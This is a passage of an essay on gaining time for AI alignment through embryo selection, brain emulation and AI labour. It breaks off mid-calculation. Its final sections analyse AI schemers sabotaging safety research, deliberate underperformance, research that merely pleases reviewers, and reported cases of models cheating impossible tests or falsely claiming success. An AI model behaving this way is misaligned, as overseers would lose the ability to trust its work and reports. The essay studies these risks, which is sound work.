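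A gain of 7 IQ points makes more difference at the top of the range than in the middle. About 0.13% of people have an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 7.1 points and the spread stayed the same, about 0.57% would. Roughly 100,000 babies conceived through IVF are born in the United States each year. If all their parents chose among ten embryos, about 570 of each year's IVF babies would have an IQ above 145, instead of 135. Most would not go into alignment, but the field is small enough for even a few dozen to matter. They would resemble today's best researchers, though, and Yudkowsky's argument requires people considerably smarter than that.

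### Eggs from stem cells, and edited genes

Larger gains would need more embryos or changes to the DNA itself. Researchers have made working mouse eggs from stem cells made from ordinary body cells. If doctors could do this with human cells, a couple could have a thousand embryos instead of ten. But the gain would only about double, from 7.1 to 15 points, because i(n) grows very slowly with the number of embryos.

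Repeating the selection would achieve much more. Laboratories could take stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, and cross these with eggs or sperm from another couple's best embryo. No embryo would have to grow into an adult between rounds. Starting with 16 unrelated couples and choosing the best of ten embryos at every stage, five rounds would give about 5 × 7.1 = 36 points. This figure is optimistic because the predictor would become less accurate as the embryos' DNA became less like that of the people it was built on. The child would also be descended about equally from 32 people, and it isn't obvious who the parents would be.

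Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so that the child's descendants also inherit the change. This is harder than selection for two reasons. First, selection can use a predictor that relies on a harmless variant people usually inherit together with the one that matters, but editing the harmless variant would do nothing. Second, each variant has such a small effect that scientists would have to edit many of them. If an average edit added 0.2 IQ points (an invented figure), a gain of 20 points would take 100 edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing serious damage, about 63% of the embryos would have at least one damaging error.

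In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos. The edits targeted a single gene, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away".

Editing genes in the brains of adults would avoid the years of waiting for children with edited genes to grow up. Doctors would have to get the editing machinery into billions of neurons without provoking a dangerous immune reaction. The edits would also work only if the variants still matter in an adult brain, and many probably act while the brain is developing.

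### From the laboratory to a working researcher

The time formula from earlier shows how little AI labour would shorten the genetic routes. Here is an invented calendar for editing embryos at many sites:

| Step | Years with humans alone | Years with AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right variants and a safe way to edit them | 8 | 0.8 |
| Test the method on animals | 5 | 4 |
| IVF and pregnancy | 1 | 1 |
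| Growing up and education | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 34 | 25.8 |

AI labour makes the first step ten times faster but the whole programme only 1.3 times faster. Embryo selection needs no further development, so it takes 21 years with or without AI. Better teaching might save a few years, since some mathematicians have done original work in their teens.

Waiting to see whether an enhancement works could add more time than AI saves. Nobody can measure how much it has raised intelligence until the children are old enough for reliable tests. Herasight's score predicts intelligence somewhat less well at age 9 or 10 than in adulthood, perhaps because genes affect intelligence less in childhood. If a government waited for ten-year-olds' results before paying for a large programme, that programme would produce its first researchers more than 30 years after the first enhanced children were born.

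Under Plan A, genetically enhanced children conceived in 2029, the year of the deal, would start work in about 2050, ten years after the planned handoff. By the planners' figures, the deal has only about a one-in-four chance of lasting that long. Enhancement therefore makes sense mainly for people such as Dai and Yudkowsky, who want a halt of several decades. Some children may be ready sooner, because Nucleus began offering embryo selection in June 2025 and its first customers' children will turn 20 in about 2046.

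### How to emulate a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the wait for children to grow up, because it copies an adult. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from imitation. A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation reproduces the brain processes that produced the diary, so it would either recall the real memory or report that there was none.

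Building one takes four steps: scanning the brain, tracing its wiring, inferring how its neurons behave, and running the model.

**Scanning.** Technicians preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Scanning a mouse brain this way would take 20 microscopes about four years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay whose rough cost estimates were made with Claude's help, estimates that a human brain would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, expands the tissue to at least 16 times its original width, so that light microscopes can see individual synapses, the connections between neurons. Combined with the fastest existing optics, it might scan a human brain in 16,000 microscope-years for about $4 billion. Coloured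 stains would also show which proteins each synapse contains, which electron microscopes mostly can't show.

**Tracing.** Software follows each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts the human work about 80-fold, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). If it did as well on human tissue, almost 4 billion hours would remain, or about two million working years. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving every neuron its own combination of coloured proteins. AI can speed up tracing more than any other step, because it is almost entirely image processing.

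**Inferring behaviour.** A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how each one responds to its inputs or how the connections change as the brain learns. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, but no one has yet emulated the worm accurately. Schons explains that the best recordings capture about half of its neurons while it is held still and less than a third while it crawls, because it twists too much for the software to follow.

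The rules of learning are harder still. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds from one moment to the next, but learning changes synapses over hours and days. The methods that image every synapse in detail destroy the tissue, so they can't track the same synapses over time. One way around this is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and preserve them at different times. Nobody knows whether an emulation would need closer to a million such measurements or a hundred million. The essay on the AI transition estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion.

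In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real speed. They guessed the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation was not an emulation. A realistic emulation running at human speed would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of the synapses in memory.

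### From a fly to a person

The fruit fly is the most complex adult animal whose brain anyone has fully mapped. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a software copy of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walks, turns and grooms its antennae. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the connections in the copy never change, so it can't form a memory. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) of Google announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map covers about 166,000 neurons and took ten years to make, according to BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project*.

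The table combines Schons's estimates with the size comparisons in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). The costs of wiring maps are based on the assumption that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume (fly = 1) | 1 | 10,000 | 30 million |
| Wiring mapped so far | All of it | Pieces of about 1 mm³ | A piece of about 1 mm³ |
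| Cost of a wiring map | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Hundreds of millions | About $100 billion |
| Cost of a first emulation | About $100 million | About $1 billion | Tens of billions |
| Date of a first emulation | In 3 to 8 years | 2030s | Late 2040s |

The map of a human brain costs more than the emulation because Schons priced the map using today's equipment and the emulation using equipment from the 2040s. A cubic millimetre is about one five-hundredth of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human brain.

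Schons calls these dates optimistic. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the first human emulation as late as the 2090s. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. Lack of funding is part of the reason, since fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

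### How much faster AI could make it

Greenblatt and Larsen think whole brain emulation is almost hopeless for a company with a lead of only months. They guess, very tentatively, that it would take three to five years from the arrival of powerful AI, assuming an enormous effort with perhaps trillions of dollars and emergency government powers over industry.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* arrives at a shorter minimum. If every experiment worked the first time, emulation might take six months from the arrival of AGI, and more realistically it would take over a year. But its author assumes that superintelligent AI removes every delay that isn't physical, whereas Plan A holds AI at human-expert level. The physical steps alone could easily take three years:

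- Neurons grown in dishes need one to three months to mature. Two rounds of experiments might take six months.
- A human brain can be scanned only once, so researchers would want to emulate several mice first. Four attempts at three months each would take a year.
- Scanning the human brain would take another year with 16,000 microscopes. Finishing in three months would take four times as many.
- Somebody has to check that the emulation stays sane. If it ran at twice human speed, watching it for one year of its own time would take six months.

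If the scan missed an important protein, the team would need another brain and another year. These figures make Greenblatt and Larsen's range look reasonable, and even a little optimistic, because the figures don't include the time needed to build the microscopes.

Schons doubts that AI would help as much as either estimate implies. The pipeline has dozens of interdependent steps, chemistry limits the speed of many of them, and much of the skill comes from years of laboratory practice. Schons's estimate of the late 2040s may still be too pessimistic for a world with millions of expert-level AIs and trillions of dollars, since Schons assumed a budget of tens of billions.

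If Plan A's expert-level AIs arrived in 2035, a three-to-five-year effort would finish between 2038 and 2040, just before the planned handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest making sure the AIs aren't scheming before giving them this work, which would delay the finish further. They also note that a company pursuing emulation might have to develop stronger AI than it would otherwise want, because the work may need abilities that weaker models lack.

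The same essay estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring the first human emulation forward by only about a week, because AI would redo most of the work faster and better. It concludes that emulations could matter for AI risk only during a global moratorium. But the State of Brain Emulation summary tells funders that anyone entering the field can have an outsized effect. Both could be right, since the summary is about neuroscience in general and the essay is about what would be ready in time.

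### What emulated researchers could do

Greenblatt and Larsen like emulation because human minds running at AI speeds could manage the transition without trusting an AI's judgement on questions that are hard to check. But the first emulations would probably not run at AI speeds. A realistic model has to update every neuron ten thousand times per simulated second, and all the chips have to exchange results before each update. That limits an emulation to about five times human speed on current hardware.

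One emulation would need chips that rent for about $40,000 an hour. By the end of 2027, the world may have the computing power of 100 million H100s, and 1% of that could run about 50 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do the work of 250 people, or more if they needed less rest. Copies of one outstanding thinker would be a large addition to a small field like agent foundations. AIs of the same ability would do far more work for the same money, so emulations would be worth the cost only if nobody could trust the AIs.

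### Safety, consent and fairness

Embryo selection carries less medical risk than editing because it changes no DNA, and any of the embryos might have been born anyway. Choosing for one trait could still affect others. Herasight, a company that sells the score, compared siblings and found that those with higher scores had slightly better health and were less neurotic, which is reassuring but comes from a source with a commercial interest.

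Children can't consent to enhancement, and it would be cruel to raise someone to rescue humanity from a problem that earlier generations created. Supporters can reply that no child chooses its genes, and that nobody would have to become an alignment researcher. But if enhanced people are free to choose other work, a programme has to produce many more of them than the field needs.

Enhancement could also widen the gap between rich and poor. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) complains that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) objects that screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Governments could pay for embryo selection for everyone who wanted it, as some already do for IVF, but it still wouldn't work equally well for everyone.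 Companies have built their predictors mostly from the DNA of people with European ancestry, and Herasight's score keeps only about two-thirds of its predictive power in African Americans. Public funding also wouldn't reduce the pressure on parents, and might increase it.

A programme designed only to produce alignment researchers would make the inequality worse, because it would get the most exceptional people per embryo by starting with already exceptional parents.

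Emulation raises its own question of consent. The volunteer dies in the process or has to be dead already, and the emulated mind may object to what the volunteer agreed to. If it is conscious, switching it off, copying it or making it work could all be serious wrongs. A team could recruit volunteers who are close to death and ask the emulation for consent as soon as it could answer, but the team could not get that consent before creating it.

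### Whether smarter people would be wiser

Intelligence helps people pursue bad aims as well as good ones. A generation of brilliant researchers might work on more powerful AI because it was more exciting or better paid than alignment. They might also find cleverer arguments for whatever they already believed. Dai, who supports enhancement, thinks humans are terrible at philosophy and strategy, and it isn't clear that a higher IQ would fix either. Companies that screen embryos select for whatever intelligence tests measure, and those tests have no tasks that require noticing that a promising plan will fail.

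Defenders of enhancement can point out that people with higher test scores do better at nearly every kind of intellectual work, so it would be strange if alignment were an exception. Not every enhanced person would need to be wise, because a larger group of very able people would include more who are both brilliant and careful. During an enforced halt, those who would rather build stronger AI would have little chance to do so. Without a halt, enhancement could easily speed up the AI race.

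### Whether anyone could trust an emulation

An emulation might not think like the person it came from. Sleeping pills, antidepressants and small genetic differences change how people learn or feel, and an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules could change in similar ways. The essay on the AI transition warns that an uploaded person might be effectively drunk or insane. It also questions whether even a perfect copy would be more trustworthy than an AI, because developers can design and test AIs much more thoroughly, and nobody knows how a person would behave after waking up in a computer with great responsibility.

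This comparison may favor AI too much. Developers can inspect a language model's internals, but they can't yet rule out a hidden goal. People who have worked with someone for thirty years have much better evidence of that person's character than any existing test provides about an AI's. That evidence would apply to an emulation of the person only if the copy were accurate, which the team could check by comparing the emulation's answers and habits with records of the original.

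However, Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, because no single brain will provide enough. Such a model would have human-like thoughts but not the memories or character of any particular person. It could help scientists study how brains produce values, but it would have no thirty-year record to rely on. Schons gives no date for the further step of copying a specific trusted person.

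Emulation could also speed up the AI development that a halt is meant to prevent. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI would come substantially sooner if people recombined and altered emulated brains instead of training networks from scratch. Breeders can improve animals without understanding their biology because evolution has already done most of the design. An emulated brain would give AI developers a similar head start. A treaty that allowed emulation would therefore have to restrict who could modify emulated brains, as well as who could train new AIs.

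## How much AI labour speeds up alignment research

The timetables for several of the five agendas relied on invented speed-ups, such as thirty times for thinking and three times for experiments. Companies and outside evaluators have recently begun to measure actual speed-ups, but nearly all their measurements are of AI research in general. Anyone who wants a figure for alignment research has to guess how the two compare.

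### Measurements inside the companies

OpenAI published two reports, both titled *Research acceleration* (September and November 2026), on what agents contribute to its research. In October, agents working without human help finished about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These were tasks that researchers had delegated, so the figures don't cover the work they kept for themselves (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

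Success depended heavily on the kind of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Longer tasks also needed more human help. According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

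By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of their own. Research would be going about four times as fast if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, but high-level planning was a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than such figures suggest, because the hardest tasks to automate become the bottleneck.

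Experiments can isolate AI's contribution better than usage figures can. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports its randomised pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and were assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up over working without AI is probably larger, but experimenters struggle to measure it directly because people no longer want to work without AI. One participant in a study of software developers admitted to withholding tasks from the study that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

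METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index of its models' capabilities. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

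*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists several reasons to treat this figure with caution. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

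METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's share of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%.

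### Research from start to finish

AI can speed up a company's research without being able to do research alone. Epoch AI tested whether AI can do research alone by asking two models to invent a training method. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently described that method in a paper neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and a strong existing method to improve on.

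*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that, on a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training times the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

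The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human paper, but both still fell short of its result. So did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the full text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out an idea already shown to work, not just coming up with one.

The test sets a high standard, however, because Epoch compared the models with a new training method that succeeded, and most new methods that people try fail and are never published. The test also covered only one task. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

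Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), asking them to answer two research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome fits OpenAI's experience that agents can do much of the building while people still make the judgements.

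Epoch also tested models on its own staff's regular work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt by one Epoch researcher.

### Agents working on alignment problems

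On at least one alignment problem, AI agents have already done much better than people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model on only a weaker model's answers. The problem stands in for people supervising AIs smarter than they are. A method scores 0% if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

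Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days by improving methods from earlier papers. The agents reached 97% after another five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents shared their findings, but they did better when researchers gave each a different starting point, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas. Soares had the opposite problem with human research leaders.

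The agents' success carried over only partly to other settings. Their best method scored 94% on new mathematics problems but 47% on coding problems. When researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents had optimised for the models and data they were given, and a method that works only on those is of little use for aligning a stronger model.

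Agents have also audited models for planted goals, labelled the weights of sparse models and repaired a proof about natural latents. In each task, as in weak-to-strong supervision, someone had already stated the problem, and the agents or their overseers could usually tell whether an attempt had worked. The results are therefore poor evidence of how much agents would speed up work on questions such as what corrigibility is, though they are better evidence for the tracing and labelling that make up a large part of interpretability.

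### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for Plan C gives planners a rough overall figure for the safety speed-up, which is how many times faster safety research goes with AI labour than with human researchers alone. The roadmap covers the period from when AI makes the labour in AI research three times as productive to when AI can do all the coding and makes that labour about fifteen times as productive. Greenblatt expects safety research to go about three times as fast on average over this period.

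In one version of the estimate, Greenblatt gets the safety speed-up by raising the AI research speed-up to the power 0.6:

safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

A 3x speed-up in AI research then gives a speed-up of 3^0.6 ≈ 1.9x in safety research, and a 15x speed-up gives about 5.1x. Ten years of safety work would take a little over five years in the first case and about two years in the second.

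A company with a six-month lead would have to go 20 times as fast to fit in the same ten years of work. By the formula, that requires an AI research speed-up of

20^(1/0.6) ≈ 147

Larsen guesses, with much uncertainty, that AI research would be going 5 to 100 times as fast when AIs first become capable enough for a handoff, which is when Plan C's pause begins. The formula converts this range into speed-ups of 2.6 to 16 times for safety research. Even at 16 times the speed, ten years of work would take seven to eight months.

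These results depend heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent | Safety speed-up when AI research goes 3 times as fast | When it goes 15 times as fast | AI research speed-up needed for a safety speed-up of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1,789 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 147 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 42 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 20 |

The exponent is a guess rather than a fit to data. Greenblatt chose it to express a belief that AI will speed up safety research less than it speeds up AI research. Fitting it would require a measure of progress in safety research alongside the capabilities index that METR used, and the field has no agreed measure of such progress. The figure of 147 is also well above the range of 3 to 15 for which Greenblatt used the formula. Above that range, Greenblatt expects safety research to fall slightly further behind, which would make the required speed-up larger.

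### Whether there is a ceiling

The formula also lacks the limit that Amdahl's law places on the overall speedup. If 40% of safety research can't go any faster, the research as a whole can go at most 2.5 times as fast, however good the AIs are. For it to go 20 times as fast, AI must be able to speed up at least 95% of the work.

The two rules make different assumptions about whether one kind of work can replace another. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work g times faster and leaves the other 40% as it was. A standard formula from economics gives the overall speed-up as

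(0.6 g^(σ − 1) + 0.4)^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily researchers can substitute the fast kind of work for the slow kind. If they can't substitute at all, σ is 0 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes g^0.6, which is Greenblatt's rule. With g at 15, the overall speed-up is 2.3 when σ is 0, 5.1 when σ is 1, and 9.4 when σ is 2.

In interpretability, extra labour can replace much of the judgement about what to study. A person who needs a day to study each circuit must choose circuits carefully, while ten thousand AI agents can study all of them. Extra labour helps much less with defining harm, because experiments can't determine what the default outcome should be. Using a single exponent for how all safety research scales with labour therefore averages over agendas that AI would speed up by very different amounts.

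### Why safety research might fall behind

Greenblatt and Larsen give several reasons to expect an exponent below 1. Developers train models on tasks they can score, and capabilities research has plenty of these, such as speeding up a training run or raising a benchmark result. Much safety research is conceptual, with little feedback to show whether an idea is right. Philosophy has the same problem, and models are good at producing arguments that merely resemble valid philosophy. Models trained to win people's approval may then produce safety work that people like even when it is wrong.

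Models also have fewer good examples to learn from in alignment than in machine learning generally, where a huge number of papers show what a useful experiment looks like. Alignment is a small, young field whose leading researchers disagree about which of its results matter, and a model's judgement may transfer badly from other fields. Greenblatt and Larsen think present models are already better at coding and AI research than at safety work. A scheming model might also do safety research badly on purpose, which would lower the speed-up further.

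The right training might close some of this gap. One proposal in the roadmap is to give models problems that they can't check but people later can. A model could try to rediscover a physics result that was left out of its training data, or design a rocket without running any tests, and engineers would then build it to see whether it flies. For alignment, a model could try to reproduce theoretical work that researchers have kept private. The habits of careful reasoning it learns might carry over to questions nobody can check. But a model that reasons better about open-ended problems is also better at AI research in general, so this training could speed up the AI race as well as safety work.

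If safety research does fall behind, AI labour makes the race more dangerous even though it speeds up safety work. Suppose that AI research goes 15 times as fast and safety research 5.1 times. Capabilities then make what used to be a year's progress in 24 days, while safety researchers get through about four months' worth of work at their old pace. If AI research went 147 times as fast, they would get through less than two months' worth for each former year of progress in capabilities. This is the strongest reason to combine AI labour with a pause, because any speed-up in safety research is a gain while capabilities stand still.

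### Why it might keep up

The 24-day calculation leaves out computing power. Greenblatt and Larsen's speed-ups apply to labour, and a company whose researchers work fifteen times as fast still has the same chips. Safety research probably depends less on chips than capabilities research does, so extra labour should speed it up more.

Suppose that progress is proportional to labour^a × computing power^(1 − a), where a is 0.5 for capabilities and 0.8 for safety (both invented figures). If labour rises 15-fold in AI research and 5.1-fold in safety research, and the supply of chips stays the same, then

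capabilities progress: 15^0.5 ≈ 3.9 times as fast

safety progress: 5.1^0.8 ≈ 3.7 times as fast

With these figures, safety research would almost keep pace, even though its labour speeds up only a third as much. The calculation can also be worked backwards from METR's result. Without AI's share of the acceleration, capabilities progress at Anthropic would be 1.18 times its historical pace instead of 1.9 times, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast. That requires AI to multiply labour by about 2.6, so safety research there should also be going about 1.6 times as fast, though nobody outside the company can say whether it is.

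The advantage depends on how many chips an agenda needs. Agent foundations needs hardly any. A new training method needs as many as a frontier model does, because its developers have to show that it works at that scale. Interpretability also needs chips, because researchers have to train a new transcoder for every model they study.

A pause would free chips that developers now use to train stronger models. Safety researchers could use those chips, but they would not get them automatically. In August, OpenAI's security restrictions cut the computing power available for training experiments on its Astra models by 59% within a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI concluded that plans for pacing AI development should also cover what happens to the computing power they restrict.

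### Months, years or longer

Large amounts of expert AI labour may arrive soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says could also do alignment research. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than swap its AIs for the best human team in the world. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had no part in the Anthropic assessment, calculates that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

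Those who think a few months of such labour could be enough want the developer to make one generation of AIs trustworthy enough to take over alignment research, which is a smaller task than solving alignment. Those AIs can then work out how to align their successors. Greenblatt and Larsen think that improving AIs by repeated testing is probably feasible once powerful AIs can help with it. If AI labour speeds up safety research by a factor of 2.6 to 16, a six-month pause would provide the equivalent of 1.3 to 8 years of ordinary research. Eight years might well be enough if making human-expert-level AI trustworthy is mostly an engineering problem. Greenblatt and Larsen don't rely on this, since they still consider an AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C.

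Kokotajlo guesses that the work would take people alone more than a decade and a billion aligned AIs a few years, which implies a surprisingly modest speed-up. If people would need 30 years and the AIs three, safety research would go only ten times as fast, even though each AI thinks a hundred times faster than a person and the AIs far outnumber human researchers. Plan A's pause of about five years would provide 13 to 79 years' worth of research at speed-ups of 2.6 to 16. That would be enough for a 30-year problem if the speed-up were at least 6.

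Sceptics doubt that the effect of AI labour can be estimated by multiplying today's research. Some want to see at least a sketch of the solution before anyone counts on AIs to fill in the details. They accept that a small team can carry out a project of perhaps ten person-years without a detailed plan, adjusting as results come in, but they don't think this works for a project as large as aligning a superintelligence. If the field is working on the wrong problems, going fifteen times as fast will mostly produce more of the wrong results. AIs that can do only ordinary machine-learning research would not notice the mistake, and AIs with enough insight to correct it might already be too dangerous to use.

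Defenders of AI labour can answer that people have no finished sketch either, and that AIs could explore many more of the candidates. The mathematical results of 2026 also count against the idea that AI can only repeat a field's usual methods. But mathematicians had stated those problems precisely, and sceptics complain that nobody has done this for alignment. The optimists' case is weakest on this point, because agents in both Epoch's test and the Kirgis study lacked the judgement that an unclear problem requires. Newer models have already overtaken those tested, though, and an ability that has improved so much in a year could improve a great deal in the next.

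An alignment version of Epoch's test would replace some of the guesswork with measurement. Researchers could keep several good alignment results unpublished, ask agents to find something equally good, and compare how the agents score on these problems and on capabilities problems of similar difficulty. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the gap between the two kinds of research was closing. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there is time for only a few rounds of testing before companies start relying on the answer.

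## Whether AI-made alignment research can be checked and trusted

Estimates of how much AI labour could shorten alignment research assume that the AIs will do the work honestly, and whether they will is one of the things alignment research has to establish. Until a company knows how to build an AI it can trust with this research, which would itself solve a large part of the alignment problem, it has no good reason to believe the AI's answers.

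Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that this circularity is less serious than it looks. He proposes that people first build an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, rather than trying to align a superintelligence directly. An aligned superintelligence could do that research too, so the expert-level researcher can't be harder to build, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. People would still have to build it with their own labour and some help from AIs they didn't fully trust.

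Plan A follows the same order, starting with guarded data centres, then moving to trustworthy AIs at human-expert level, and then to the harder problem. Alexander imagines tens of billions of researcher-years of work at that stage. Alexander thinks AIs may become misaligned only gradually as they grow more capable, so expert-level AIs might still be fairly cooperative. The plan doesn't depend on this.

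Safeguards can limit what an AI does, but they can't make its research correct. People have to take the research out of the data centre to use it, and if developers train the next model with a flawed method, the safeguards won't contain the flaw.

Doing the work in this order also adds time. Suppose that alignment would take people 30 years and that trusted AIs could do it ten times as fast, in three years. But if the first six years' worth of work goes into making the AIs trustworthy, and untrusted AIs can only double the speed of that part, it takes three years by itself. The rest takes another 2.4 years, for a total of 5.4. Plan A's pause lasts about five years, although some of the early work could happen before it begins.

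### Sabotage, approval and honest mistakes

Alignment research done by an AI can mislead people because the AI is deliberately deceiving them, because training has taught it to please its reviewers, or because nobody has noticed a mistake.

In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen rank sabotage of safety research as the second greatest danger before a handoff to AIs, behind AIs planting their own goals in their successors. A scheming AI has a motive for sabotage because good safety research might expose it. If the sabotage worked, people might hand off to AIs that had tricked them, or have so little sound research that they would have to gamble. A schemer might also want to solve alignment and keep the solution secret, because a successor with different goals could threaten it as well as us.

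Carlsmith thought in 2025 that existing models were very unlikely to be scheming. The first expert-level AI researchers might not scheme either, if developers built them in much the same way. Carlsmith also reports the contrary view that any AI able to do serious science at the level of the best humans would scheme by default, perhaps because it would start asking itself what it really wanted. Since then, AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades. Anyone who holds the contrary view now has to say either that the models that solved them are already scheming or that mathematics doesn't count as serious science. Nobody has shown that these models are scheming, but a capable schemer would try to hide it.

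An AI that isn't scheming against its developers can still learn to produce research that merely looks good. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could lead developers to release a misaligned AI. Suppose an AI's early papers contain 100 errors and reviewers catch 80. Training on the reviewers' verdicts teaches the AI to avoid errors like those 80. Its later papers might then contain only errors like the 20 the reviewers missed, and the reviewers would find nothing wrong.

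Models sometimes cheat or falsely report success when they can't do a task. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. The testers could easily catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. It would be harder to catch in alignment research, where nobody knows which tasks are impossible.

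Honest mistakes can also be hard to spot, especially if no human would make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a test for scheming and puts the words "scheming test" in the file name, where the model taking the test might read them. Human experts also make mistakes, sometimes as a whole field. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in the aether, a medium that they thought carried light, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake, but developers who wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is aligned may get no chance to correct theirs.

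### Many papers with one assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can reach the wrong conclusion by treating the papers as independent. Suppose that developers think there is a 30% chance that their next model is a schemer, and that AIs write ten papers about it. Each reports a result that is twice as likely for an honest model as for a schemer. If the results are independent, the chance that the model is a schemer falls to

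(0.3 / 2¹⁰) / (0.3 / 2¹⁰ + 0.7) ≈ 0.04%

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and in that case a schemer would have produced the same ten results as an honest model. The chance that the model is a schemer is then about

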